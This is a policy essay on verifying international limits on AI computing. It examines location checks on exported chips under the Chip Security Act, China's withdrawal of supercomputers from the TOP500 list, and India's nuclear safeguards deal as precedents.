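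How useful the records would be depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10^27 operations, sites below the cap would hardly matter, and BIS's files would cover most of the overseas clusters that did matter. If it were 10^24, the files would miss sites that could exceed the limit in about two weeks.

The files would also go out of date, as sales records do. According to the EconoTimes report on the five countries, Malaysia's trade ministry knew that a company called Speedmatrix had brought chips into the country, but in November it was still checking whether they had lawfully left.

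## The Chip Security Act and location checks on chips

Malaysian officials might have settled their questions about Speedmatrix sooner if its chips had been able to report their locations. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that their AI chips have not reached China illegally. One way is location verification, which means timing a chip's replies to servers at known places. Treaty inspectors could use the same check to confirm that declared chips stay near their declared sites, but China has already accused Nvidia of hiding such functions in its chips.

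### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The original Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to have every covered chip fitted with location verification. Later versions are looser. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed one in March 2026, and in June Huizenga proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let Commerce choose among several kinds of check:

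- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks by software or firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip)
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chips have not gone to a prohibited country

Commerce would have 210 days to report its plans to Congress and a year to put the rules into force. It could also keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and make designers, sellers and shippers supply the information. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely, or any location check that needs hardware changes, but it does not forbid them either. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

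Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also wants the record of chips to be compulsory because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". The Act's text supports both points. Commerce could comply fully by collecting statements from companies, which would be of very little use to a future verifier.

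The Chip Security Act's prospects improved on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

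A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill requires businesses to track their chips. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the bill. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill's version of the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, was weaker than the original, so the tracking terms may also have changed since June. If Congress keeps the June deadlines and the bill becomes law around the new year, the rules would take effect around the end of 2027.

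The package would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, so Beijing would see mandatory chip tracking introduced by the same law that denies it chips.

### Locating a chip by its delay

A location check relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
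2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
3. The server measures the round trip. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five going each way.
4. Five milliseconds at 200 kilometres each is 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is somewhere within that distance of the server.
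5. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

A circle of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so a single check could not show which of three countries the chip was in. It would rule out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. This is harder in Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to exclude China.

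The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so a chip can seem much farther away than it is. If a chip in Singapore took 40 milliseconds to answer, the result would show only that it was within 4,000 kilometres, and the owner would need other evidence that it was not in China.

Avellar and Grunewald note that smugglers could delay a reply to obscure a chip's location, or use fast private links to make the chip seem closer. A link at nearly the speed of light would carry signals about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which widens the 10-millisecond circle to a radius of 1,500 kilometres. A circle of that size around a server in Singapore still excludes China. Smugglers would gain more by copying a chip's key, because a computer beside the server could then answer for the chip while it ran in Shenzhen.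 They could also take over the server and falsify its measurements.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Developers have already tested a basic version on the H100.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

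Nvidia has since partly settled the matter. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates location from signal delays and data reported by the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about a quarter of the number in one large data centre.

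Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, which estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify a region and usually a country, but often too coarse to distinguish data centres in the same city.

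### What a location check would miss

Location checks can't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. Even if Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia had passed every check, investigators would still not have known that Chinese companies were renting them. Verifying a treaty limit on training runs would require other methods, such as the audits of computing time and network traffic that Baker and colleagues propose.

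The check also works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong could not respond. A treaty body with a full register of chips could at least list those that had stopped responding, but it would have to find out why.

Some chips would be broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of a million registered H100s would fail each year. An owner who hid 4,500 working chips and reported them broken could use them to reach a treaty limit of 10^24 operations in under three days. Inspectors would therefore need to see the broken chips, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires.

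Chips that were never registered would not show up in location checks, even as unresponsive. Avellar and Grunewald draw a similar lesson from Iraq, where nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

### Ten methods for location, user and use

Timing a chip's replies is one of ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald think could be in place in about a year. They sort the methods by what each one checks:

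- Location: whether a chip is still where the exporter was allowed to send it. The methods are document checks, on-site inspections, fixed cameras, guided video tours, return requests and signal delays.
- User: whether the buyer is who it claims to be. Exporters would investigate who owns their customers, and auditors would review those investigations.
- Use: whether the customer is doing what it declared. Exporters would compare the declared use with the customer's line of business, and auditors would check how much computing a cloud company had supplied to each customer.

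Avellar and Grunewald rate only three methods as highly effective: on-site inspections, return requests and signal delays, all of which check location. They rate the cloud audits as medium and the line-of-business check as low, and neither involves inspecting the code a chip is running. A treaty that restricted particular uses of AI would most need checks on how chips are used, which is where these methods are weakest.

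To make a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing, 300 random requests would be enough for a 95% chance of picking at least one, whether the register listed 100,000 chips or a million.

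On-site inspections are the most established method, but smugglers have fooled inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme that allegedly sent servers to China and left in their place non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that companies should submit their representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors should check those credentials on arrival and make sure the equipment runs.

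BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald would leave much of the work to exporters and independent auditors. They see export enforcement as a chance to test the methods before they are needed for an international agreement.

If Beijing agreed, inspectors could use site visits, cameras and return requests to check Huawei's chips as easily as Nvidia's. Delay checks would require Huawei to write its own firmware and protect its own keys.

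### The dispute over the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, about two weeks after the US government had cleared the way for sales of the chip to resume. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Cotton and Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier.

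The regulator gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers. American opponents of the bill make a similar argument against location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the checks could compromise the systems that run on the chips. A function that only signs a random number is much narrower than a kill switch, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust Nvidia's claim that the function did nothing else.

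In August 2025 Chinese officials urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Beijing also objected in July 2026 when lawmakers moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

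Fear of tracking was probably only part of the reason for this guidance, which also gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Beijing later let AI companies that were short of computing power import some H200s, so officials seem to have considered the risk tolerable for some purposes. Even so, the regulator had publicly described tracking functions in American chips as a security threat.

### Whether enforcement spoils the tool

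The dispute lends support to what might be called the contamination argument. The United States introduces location checks to keep chips away from China, and China treats them as hostile surveillance and warns its companies against them. If negotiators later proposed the same checks as a neutral way to monitor a treaty, Chinese officials would have to accept checks they had warned their own companies against. Meanwhile, buyers who dislike being tracked have another reason to choose chips without the checks, so the checks cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

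The bill could give Chinese buyers good reason to complain. The June text has no exemption for licensed sales to China, so a company that legally bought H200s might have to let in American auditors or let its chips respond to American servers.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could waive the location-check requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and the department's other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. The drafters evidently thought buyers might switch to those chips. The waiver would end the checks just when untracked chips were becoming common. But few buyers outside China can switch yet, because Huawei's output is still small and Chinese customers want most of it.

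The history of spy satellites suggests that a country can come to accept a tool first used against it. The Soviet Union condemned American reconnaissance satellites in the early 1960s, but in 1972 the two countries agreed not to interfere with the satellites they would use to verify limits on nuclear weapons. By then the Soviet Union had its own satellites, so each country could monitor the other. China might similarly come to accept location checks if it could use them on American chips too. But location checks may be harder to accept than satellites, which observe from outside, because they run inside machines that may be handling state secrets.

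Supporters of the bill can also reply that export enforcement pays for development and field testing that no treaty would fund. The funding part of this reply is weak because the servers would cost $12.5 million a year, about half a percent of what Nvidia earned from H200-generation sales to China in a single quarter. Two governments that wanted a treaty could easily afford that.

Practical experience is harder to get, because smugglers have a strong financial motive to beat the checks, and their attempts would reveal weaknesses that a cooperative trial might miss, as the replica servers did. A treaty with deadlines as short as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also leave little time for testing.

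But Nvidia could test location checks without installing them on every exported chip. It can add the function through a firmware update, so it could develop the checks now on chips in friendly countries and extend them to others after an agreement. This would provide most of the experience and give Beijing less to object to. It would not help catch smuggled chips, which are the bill's target, because their owners could refuse the update.

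### From an American tracker to a treaty monitor

The same timing method could serve either purpose, but a treaty would need different rules about who controls it. The table compares the system Nvidia and Commerce could run under the June text with what a two-sided agreement would need.

| | American tracker | Treaty monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Nvidia places a secret key in each chip and can run the servers | Neither side can copy a key or answer for a missing chip |
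| Who can inspect the design | Nvidia and its government; buyers have no guaranteed right | Experts from both sides can examine the firmware and servers |
| Who receives the data | BIS, through audits and Commerce's optional record | Both governments or a body they trust, under agreed limits |
| Which chips it covers | Exported American chips | Chips in both countries, including Huawei's |

Both the United States and China could use the keys to cheat. If Nvidia kept copies of the keys, Washington could move chips from a declared site to a secret one and have a computer near the server answer in their place. Chinese inspectors would see a full set of correct replies. To rule this out, the two sides would have to watch the keys being created, or have each chip generate its own key in a way both could verify.

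Both sides would also need to examine the design, partly to confirm that the firmware reports only location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it planned to publish the code for the part of its fleet software that customers install. This would help, but inspectors would still need proof that the chips were running the published code and that the firmware and circuits beneath it contained nothing hidden. Some researchers propose that the two countries design such hardware together.

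The data would be the easiest part to change technically. Fleet Intelligence verifies chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A treaty body could receive the same results, or only a daily count of the chips at each declared site. To produce that count for sites in China, the body would need landmark servers near those sites, and therefore in China, with seals or guards to stop the host from tampering. It would need the same in the United States, where the June text leaves every chip untracked.

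## Supercomputers: monitored sales, denial and lost visibility

In the late 1980s the United States sold India a supercomputer under American guard, much like placing a treaty monitor inside the computer centre. In 2015 it refused to sell processors to some Chinese supercomputing centres, and a few years later China stopped entering its best machines in the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. These events don't clearly show that denying sales reduces visibility, because China was designing its own processors before the refusal and the ranking never gave anyone a right to inspect the machines.

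### A guarded computer in New Delhi

Supercomputers can forecast the weather, break codes and help design nuclear weapons, so the countries that made them wanted some control over who used them. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) describes an international arrangement that denied access to nationals of countries embargoed by CoCom, the Western group that coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds while American officials were still trying to agree on a policy.

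By 1991 the United States and Japan had agreed to consult each other before selling a supercomputer to any country that posed a security or proliferation concern. White House press secretary Marlin Fitzwater said such sales would require "strict safeguards against misuse". The rules covered computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, negotiators took a year to reach a tentative agreement on safeguards, partly because some Americans feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In October 1987 India settled for a weaker machine than the Cray XMP-24 it had asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* called the deal the first such American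 sale to a non-Western country.

Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the computer went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct US security until 1994. The safeguards seem to have kept other users out. Indian newspapers reported that aeronautical engineers had tried and failed to get access to the machine for urgent calculations. Cray later cited these reports as evidence that the safeguards worked, though it had an interest in selling India another computer. The reports also can't show whether every job the centre ran was about the weather.

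Monitored sales did not stop India from building its own machines. In 1991, a state research centre founded in 1988 completed the PARAM 8000, a supercomputer built with imported processors.

The wider system of safeguards weakened mainly because the United States wanted to sell more computers. According to Johnston (1998), supporters of looser controls won almost every dispute in the early Clinton years. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that favoured strict controls, obtained a State Department memo that proposed ending the agreement with Japan unless Japan accepted a higher threshold.

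Two proposed supercomputer sales to Israel raised doubts about whether the United States could monitor how the machines were used. One was a Cray that many people would be able to use over a network, and an American official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The other was for a secret military site. A US review group voted against the sale because, in the words of a Cray official, the machine was going into a "black hole". The US government then stopped requiring security plans for computers below 7,000 Mtops, 36 times the 1991 threshold. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* explains that this allowed the sale even though American staff could not enter the site.

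### The 2015 refusal and TaihuLight

China's supercomputers were easier to follow because their operators advertised them. The Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, has appeared twice a year since 1993. To enter, an operator runs Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, and submits its speed. Speeds are in petaflops (10^15 operations a second) or exaflops (10^18).

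In February 2015 the United States restricted sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built Tianhe-2, then ranked the world's fastest supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) also named supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It said NUDT had used American parts to build Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, and that both were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". In April it became public that Washington had refused to license Intel processors for Chinese supercomputing centres.

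Fourteen months later, a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, entered the TOP500 list at number one. It ran Linpack at 93 petaflops, nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016), it used 40,960 processors "exclusively designed and built in China".

TaihuLight's builder was making supercomputers without American chips four years before the 2015 ban. Its BlueLight system used a 16-core ShenWei processor that was already the third generation of its line, TOP500 reported. The South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* says China began building such machines after the ban, and the timing does suggest that the refusal led China to replace Intel. But TaihuLight's 260-core processor was more than 20 times as fast as BlueLight's, and it is very unlikely that anyone designed it, made 40,960 copies and assembled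 the machine in 14 months. The 2015 listing also did not cover TaihuLight's builder or the Wuxi centre that housed the machine.

The refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2, whose operators had to replace its Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of its arithmetic. HPCwire (2017) reports that they planned to install a Chinese accelerator by 2016 but were late. NUDT had probably begun work on the design before the listing, since it presented the design at a conference only months later, in 2015. The refusal may have made what had been a backup plan the main one.

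The US action also affected Chinese policy. Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who co-founded the Top500, visited Wuxi in September 2016. In *International HPC Activities*, he summed up the Chinese attitude since the US action as "Anything but from the US". He reported that China's next generation of machines, which aimed to reach an exaflop, would use no American chips. American restrictions strengthened an existing programme, as they did with AI chips after 2022.

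### Why the fastest machines left the list

The refusal did not immediately make China more secretive. Dongarra's 2016 slides give TaihuLight's cost, power use, chip layout and number of processors, along with a web address where people could apply to use it. China had about a third of the systems on the list that year.

China withdrew in stages, which may be why sources disagree about the date. insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, Tom's Hardware to about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. The table shows the main disclosures alongside the American listings.

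| Date | New US listings | What Chinese operators disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and three centres | Tianhe-2 was already on the list |
| June 2016 | None | TaihuLight entered, with full details |
| June 2019 | Five supercomputer and chip developers | Operators withdrew two faster machines that year |
| March–April 2021 | Seven more bodies, including the Wuxi and Shenzhen centres | Two exascale machines ran Linpack but did not enter |
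| June 2026 | None | LineShine entered, without naming its chipmaker |

Chinese secrecy about new supercomputers appears to have begun before each round of sanctions, so the sanctions cannot simply have caused the silence that followed. The South China Morning Post's unnamed sources said that officials had held back new machines before the June 2019 export-control listing to avoid inflaming the trade dispute. Data Center Dynamics cites reports of two machines, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, that were provisionally entered in the 2019 rankings and withdrawn before publication; either would have ranked first. The Next Platform found that the two exascale machines ran their tests in March 2021, a month before the new export-control listings. A contact at a Chinese facility was unhappy that the work would go unrecognised, so the decision to keep quiet had apparently been made early.

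Fear of further sanctions fits this order better. The South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quotes an unnamed Chinese scientist as saying that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. It also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, warning that companies that excelled on the list might be blacklisted. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit. But he was speculating when he told Ling, in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that taking first place might provoke new restrictions.

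The fear was reasonable, because American officials had used public information against Chinese developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) justified listing the computer maker Sugon partly by noting that the company had "publicly acknowledged" military customers.

Military secrecy may have contributed to the change but does not explain it well. NUDT is a military university, and it had entered its machines for years. According to the 2019 listing, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute, whose ShenWei line included TaihuLight's processor, belongs to a Chinese military research institute. Both organisations already had these ties when they were publicising their machines. Chinese scientists also kept publishing research done on the exascale machines, which would be odd if the aim was to hide their existence.

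The Next Platform could not confirm any single reason. Some of its sources thought China wanted to avoid a short spell at the top before the American machine Frontier overtook it. That might explain 2021, but not the two machines withdrawn in 2019.

LineShine entered the rankings at number one in June 2026. Its designers told Dongarra that they felt free to submit it because they had built it without government funding, according to World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. This implies a restriction on submitting state-funded machines, whatever the motive. The Shenzhen centre that houses LineShine had been on the American list since 2021, so it had less to lose from attention. The company that made LineShine's processors may have more to lose, and the designers have not named it.

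### What outsiders still learned

The United States lost information that operators had disclosed voluntarily. It had no right to inspect TaihuLight or any other machine on the list, and operators chose which machines to enter. An entry described a computer's hardware and speed but not the work it did. Many American operators also stay off the list. Reuters notes that most large cloud companies do not enter their AI systems, at least one of which was probably faster than the top American machine in 2025.

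Even so, outsiders lost a regular, comparable record of China's supercomputers. China had 173 systems on the TOP500 list in mid-2022, more than any other country. By November 2026 it had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China also publishes its own top 100, but insideHPC found that it also left out the exascale machines.

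Researchers recovered much of the missing information. Chinese scientists wanted credit for their work even when their institutions could not seek it through the ranking, and they described work on the machines in papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The Next Platform used papers like these in *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* to work out that SMIC had probably made the processors for one machine, OceanLight, and that one AI model had run on 96,000 of its nodes. David Kahaner, who runs a group that tracks Asian technology, gave further figures at a conference in 2021.

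The reconstructed figures were less reliable than official entries. Early reports put the second exascale machine, Tianhe-3, at 1.05 exaflops on Linpack. A few weeks later Kahaner put it at 1.3, or 24% more, because the earlier figure came from an unfinished system. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* questioned whether the reported speeds were for 64-bit arithmetic. Chips do less precise arithmetic faster, so a misunderstanding about precision could change an estimate severalfold.

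### From one machine to millions of chips

Even a full technical description of a supercomputer may be of little help to someone who wants to count chips. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the number of nodes, the layout of the processor and the amount of memory in each one. The machine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, or 45,360 processors in total. But the report says that the manufacturer and the production process "are not stated". An inspector could count the processors in this machine but would not know which factory to ask about others.

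That gap matters more for AI chips because China is making so many of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million this year, 33 times the number of processors in LineShine. At 16-bit precision, which is common in AI training, LineShine's peak speed equals that of about 11,000 H100s, or 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of China's total at the end of 2025. Missing one such machine would barely affect an estimate of that total, but it would matter under a treaty limit of 10^24 operations, which LineShine could reach in about two days at half its peak speed.

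Publications are also a poor guide to AI chips. A supercomputer is a single named project whose users want to publish, and a few specialists can follow every machine of its kind. AI chips of one model go to many companies, which have commercial reasons not to disclose how many they own or what they run on them. Whistleblowers might replace some of the lost information, but they would take risks that people who submit work for a prize do not.

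The Indian model would be easier to extend. Guards could not watch a million chips one by one, but a large data centre now holds hundreds of thousands, so inspectors could be stationed at the biggest sites, much as Americans were in New Delhi. They would need more than a list of authorised users, because the data centre's owner might be the one breaking the rules.

LineShine also raises a problem of definition, because it contains no specialised AI chips. Its designers built circuits for AI arithmetic into general-purpose processors, and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California calls the lack of stronger controls on such processors "a loophole in the current regulations". A treaty register that covered only specialised AI chips would omit all 45,360 of LineShine's processors.

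## India's reactors: supply in exchange for inspection

India accepted American guards around its weather computer because it could not buy the computer without them. It had already accepted foreign inspectors at its imported nuclear plants on similar terms. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, its nuclear suppliers stopped selling to it, and it built reactors that were closed to foreign inspectors. More than 30 years later, when India was short of uranium, it opened some of those reactors to inspection in exchange for fuel.

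### Inspectors came with the imports

A power reactor can help a country make bombs because some of its uranium fuel turns into plutonium as it runs. In 1953 President Eisenhower nevertheless offered American nuclear technology to other countries. According to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, buyers had to promise to use it peacefully and admit inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, later took over much of the inspection. Its safeguards use visits, cameras and seals to check records of nuclear material.

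States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India never joined, so its safeguards covered only particular plants and materials, nearly all of them imported. A reactor that India built itself and ran on Indian uranium had no inspectors.

As India's foreign minister described it to the Parliament of India (1981), a 1963 agreement committed the United States to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur. India would use no other enriched fuel there, and the fuel would be under safeguards. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971. Canada supplied two more reactors, in Rajasthan, which also came under safeguards.

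CIRUS, an earlier research reactor, had no inspectors. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium. India promised only that it would use them peacefully. The Congressional Research Service says CIRUS reportedly produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The State Department later said the debate over whether India had broken its contract was inconclusive, partly because the two governments had never agreed on what "peaceful purposes" meant.

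### The cutoff and India's own reactors

The United States responded to the test by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. Seven countries attended its first meetings in London in 1975, and 15 belonged by the following year. Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required any country without recognised nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including plants it had built itself, to receive American nuclear exports. The law applied to existing agreements after two years, so it ended normal American fuel supplies to Tarapur. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

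American officials had less influence over India than these rules implied. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* counted 15 major Indian nuclear facilities in operation or under construction. The United States had supplied only Tarapur, and 12 of the 15 had no IAEA safeguards. India said it would accept full safeguards only if the superpowers did too. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued more optimistically in the 1980s that Washington and India's other suppliers might still keep the programme peaceful if they enforced their controls together.

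The inspections at Tarapur continued after the United States stopped supplying fuel. In 1982 Washington proposed that France supply it instead, according to the foreign minister's statement to the Rajya Sabha (1982), India's upper house. The rest of the 1963 agreement and the 1971 safeguards would stay in force, so the United States could stop selling fuel without giving India a reason to expel the inspectors.

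India expanded by building its own reactors. Before it withdrew, Canada had given India blueprints for heavy-water reactors, which did not need enriched uranium. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's list of power reactors and the dates they joined the grid, and on the assumption that the imported reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan were under safeguards from the start.

| Stage | Power reactors under safeguards | Power reactors outside safeguards |
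|---|---|---|
| 1974, year of the test | 3 (420 MW) | None |
| 1985 | 4 (620 MW) | 2 (390 MW) |
| 1995 | 4 (620 MW) | 6 (1,270 MW) |
| 2005 | 4 (620 MW) | 11 (2,690 MW) |
| The 2006 plan, due by 2014 | 14 (4,380 MW) | 8 (2,350 MW) |

Power reactors already under inspection remained so after the cutoff, but nearly all the growth in India's nuclear power over the next 30 years was outside inspection. India would probably have built some of the uninspected reactors anyway, because it had planned a self-sufficient nuclear industry since well before the test. The Arms Control Association says isolation reinforced India's preference for self-sufficiency, much as American controls reinforced China's existing chip programme.

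Isolation probably also kept the industry small. In 2006 India's 15 reactors could supply about 3 gigawatts, less than half as much as China's nine. Most Indian reactors could produce 220 megawatts, while 1,000 megawatts was common elsewhere. India also spent less on nuclear power than the larger nuclear states, so the cutoff was not the only reason.

The weapons programme suffered less. India's own Dhruva research reactor started up in 1985, and together with CIRUS it could make 25 to 35 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three or four bombs. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. A government that reserves scarce uranium for its weapons programme first can keep that programme running while power stations run short. A shortage of AI chips might likewise slow China's commercial AI more than a secret state project.

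### What the fuel shortage bought

India has less than 1% of the world's uranium reserves. By the mid-2000s, its mill at Jaduguda produced 220 tons of uranium concentrate a year, while the 13 reactors that ran on natural uranium needed 300. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the heavy-water reactors' output fell from 80% of capacity in 2002–03 to 50% in 2007–08.

The foreign cutoff only partly explained the fuel shortage. The auditor thought India had enough uranium in the ground for a much larger industry, and criticised the Department of Atomic Energy for seeking approval for four more reactors when it knew fuel would be short. Local governments had also delayed new mines. But the Suppliers Group's rules kept India from importing enough uranium to make up the shortfall.

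The shortage gave India a reason to negotiate. Varadarajan (2008) writes that Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's government first approached Washington to end the uncertainty over Tarapur's fuel. By May 2008, the head of India's nuclear power company was publicly calling for an early agreement because its reactors were running at 48%, the Asian Age reported in *SOS on uranium fuel supply* (2008).

In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek an end to the ban on nuclear trade, and Singh promised to separate India's civilian plants from its military ones. Congress passed the necessary waivers in December 2006. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that September. The agreement took effect in May 2009. Rediff reported that India placed two home-built reactors at Rajasthan under it in October 2009.

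India's plan, set out in its Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), would place ten more reactors under safeguards, raising the safeguarded share of reactor capacity from 19% to 65%. Only the rise from 39% to 65% was due to the deal, which added eight home-built reactors with a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts. The other two, large Russian reactors under construction at Kudankulam, would have come under safeguards without the deal and raised the share from 19% to 39%.

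In return, Washington promised to help India buy fuel from several countries and build a reserve to last the reactors' lifetimes. If supplies failed, the two governments would turn to other suppliers, including France and Russia. These terms addressed what had gone wrong at Tarapur. India agreed to permanent safeguards but reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. The Congressional Research Service therefore questioned how permanent the safeguards would be.

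The United States got much less than its 1978 law had demanded. India kept eight power reactors outside the deal, along with its enrichment plants and its experimental breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use. It would also decide for itself which future reactors counted as civilian. Its main test for including a plant was whether inspections would harm national security, so the plants most useful for weapons were the least likely to be included.

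The deal had a geopolitical motive as well as fuel. The India Forum (2019) says its significance lies in the Bush administration's geopolitical strategy. India had been short of secure fuel for three decades, and that alone had not produced an agreement. The shortage meant Washington could offer fuel in exchange for inspections, but Washington also had to want India as a partner enough to ask for less in return.

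The deal gave India a lasting reason to keep accepting inspections. In 2012 the government told Parliament that nine reactors under safeguards were running at full capacity on imported fuel. The reactors that relied on domestic uranium had to run at lower power.

### Uranium freed for weapons

Critics objected that imports would help the weapons programme even if inspectors accounted for all the foreign fuel. Each ton of uranium that India bought for a civilian reactor could free a ton of its own for military use. In 2005, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam recommended that India classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, fuel them with imports and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapon-grade plutonium production".

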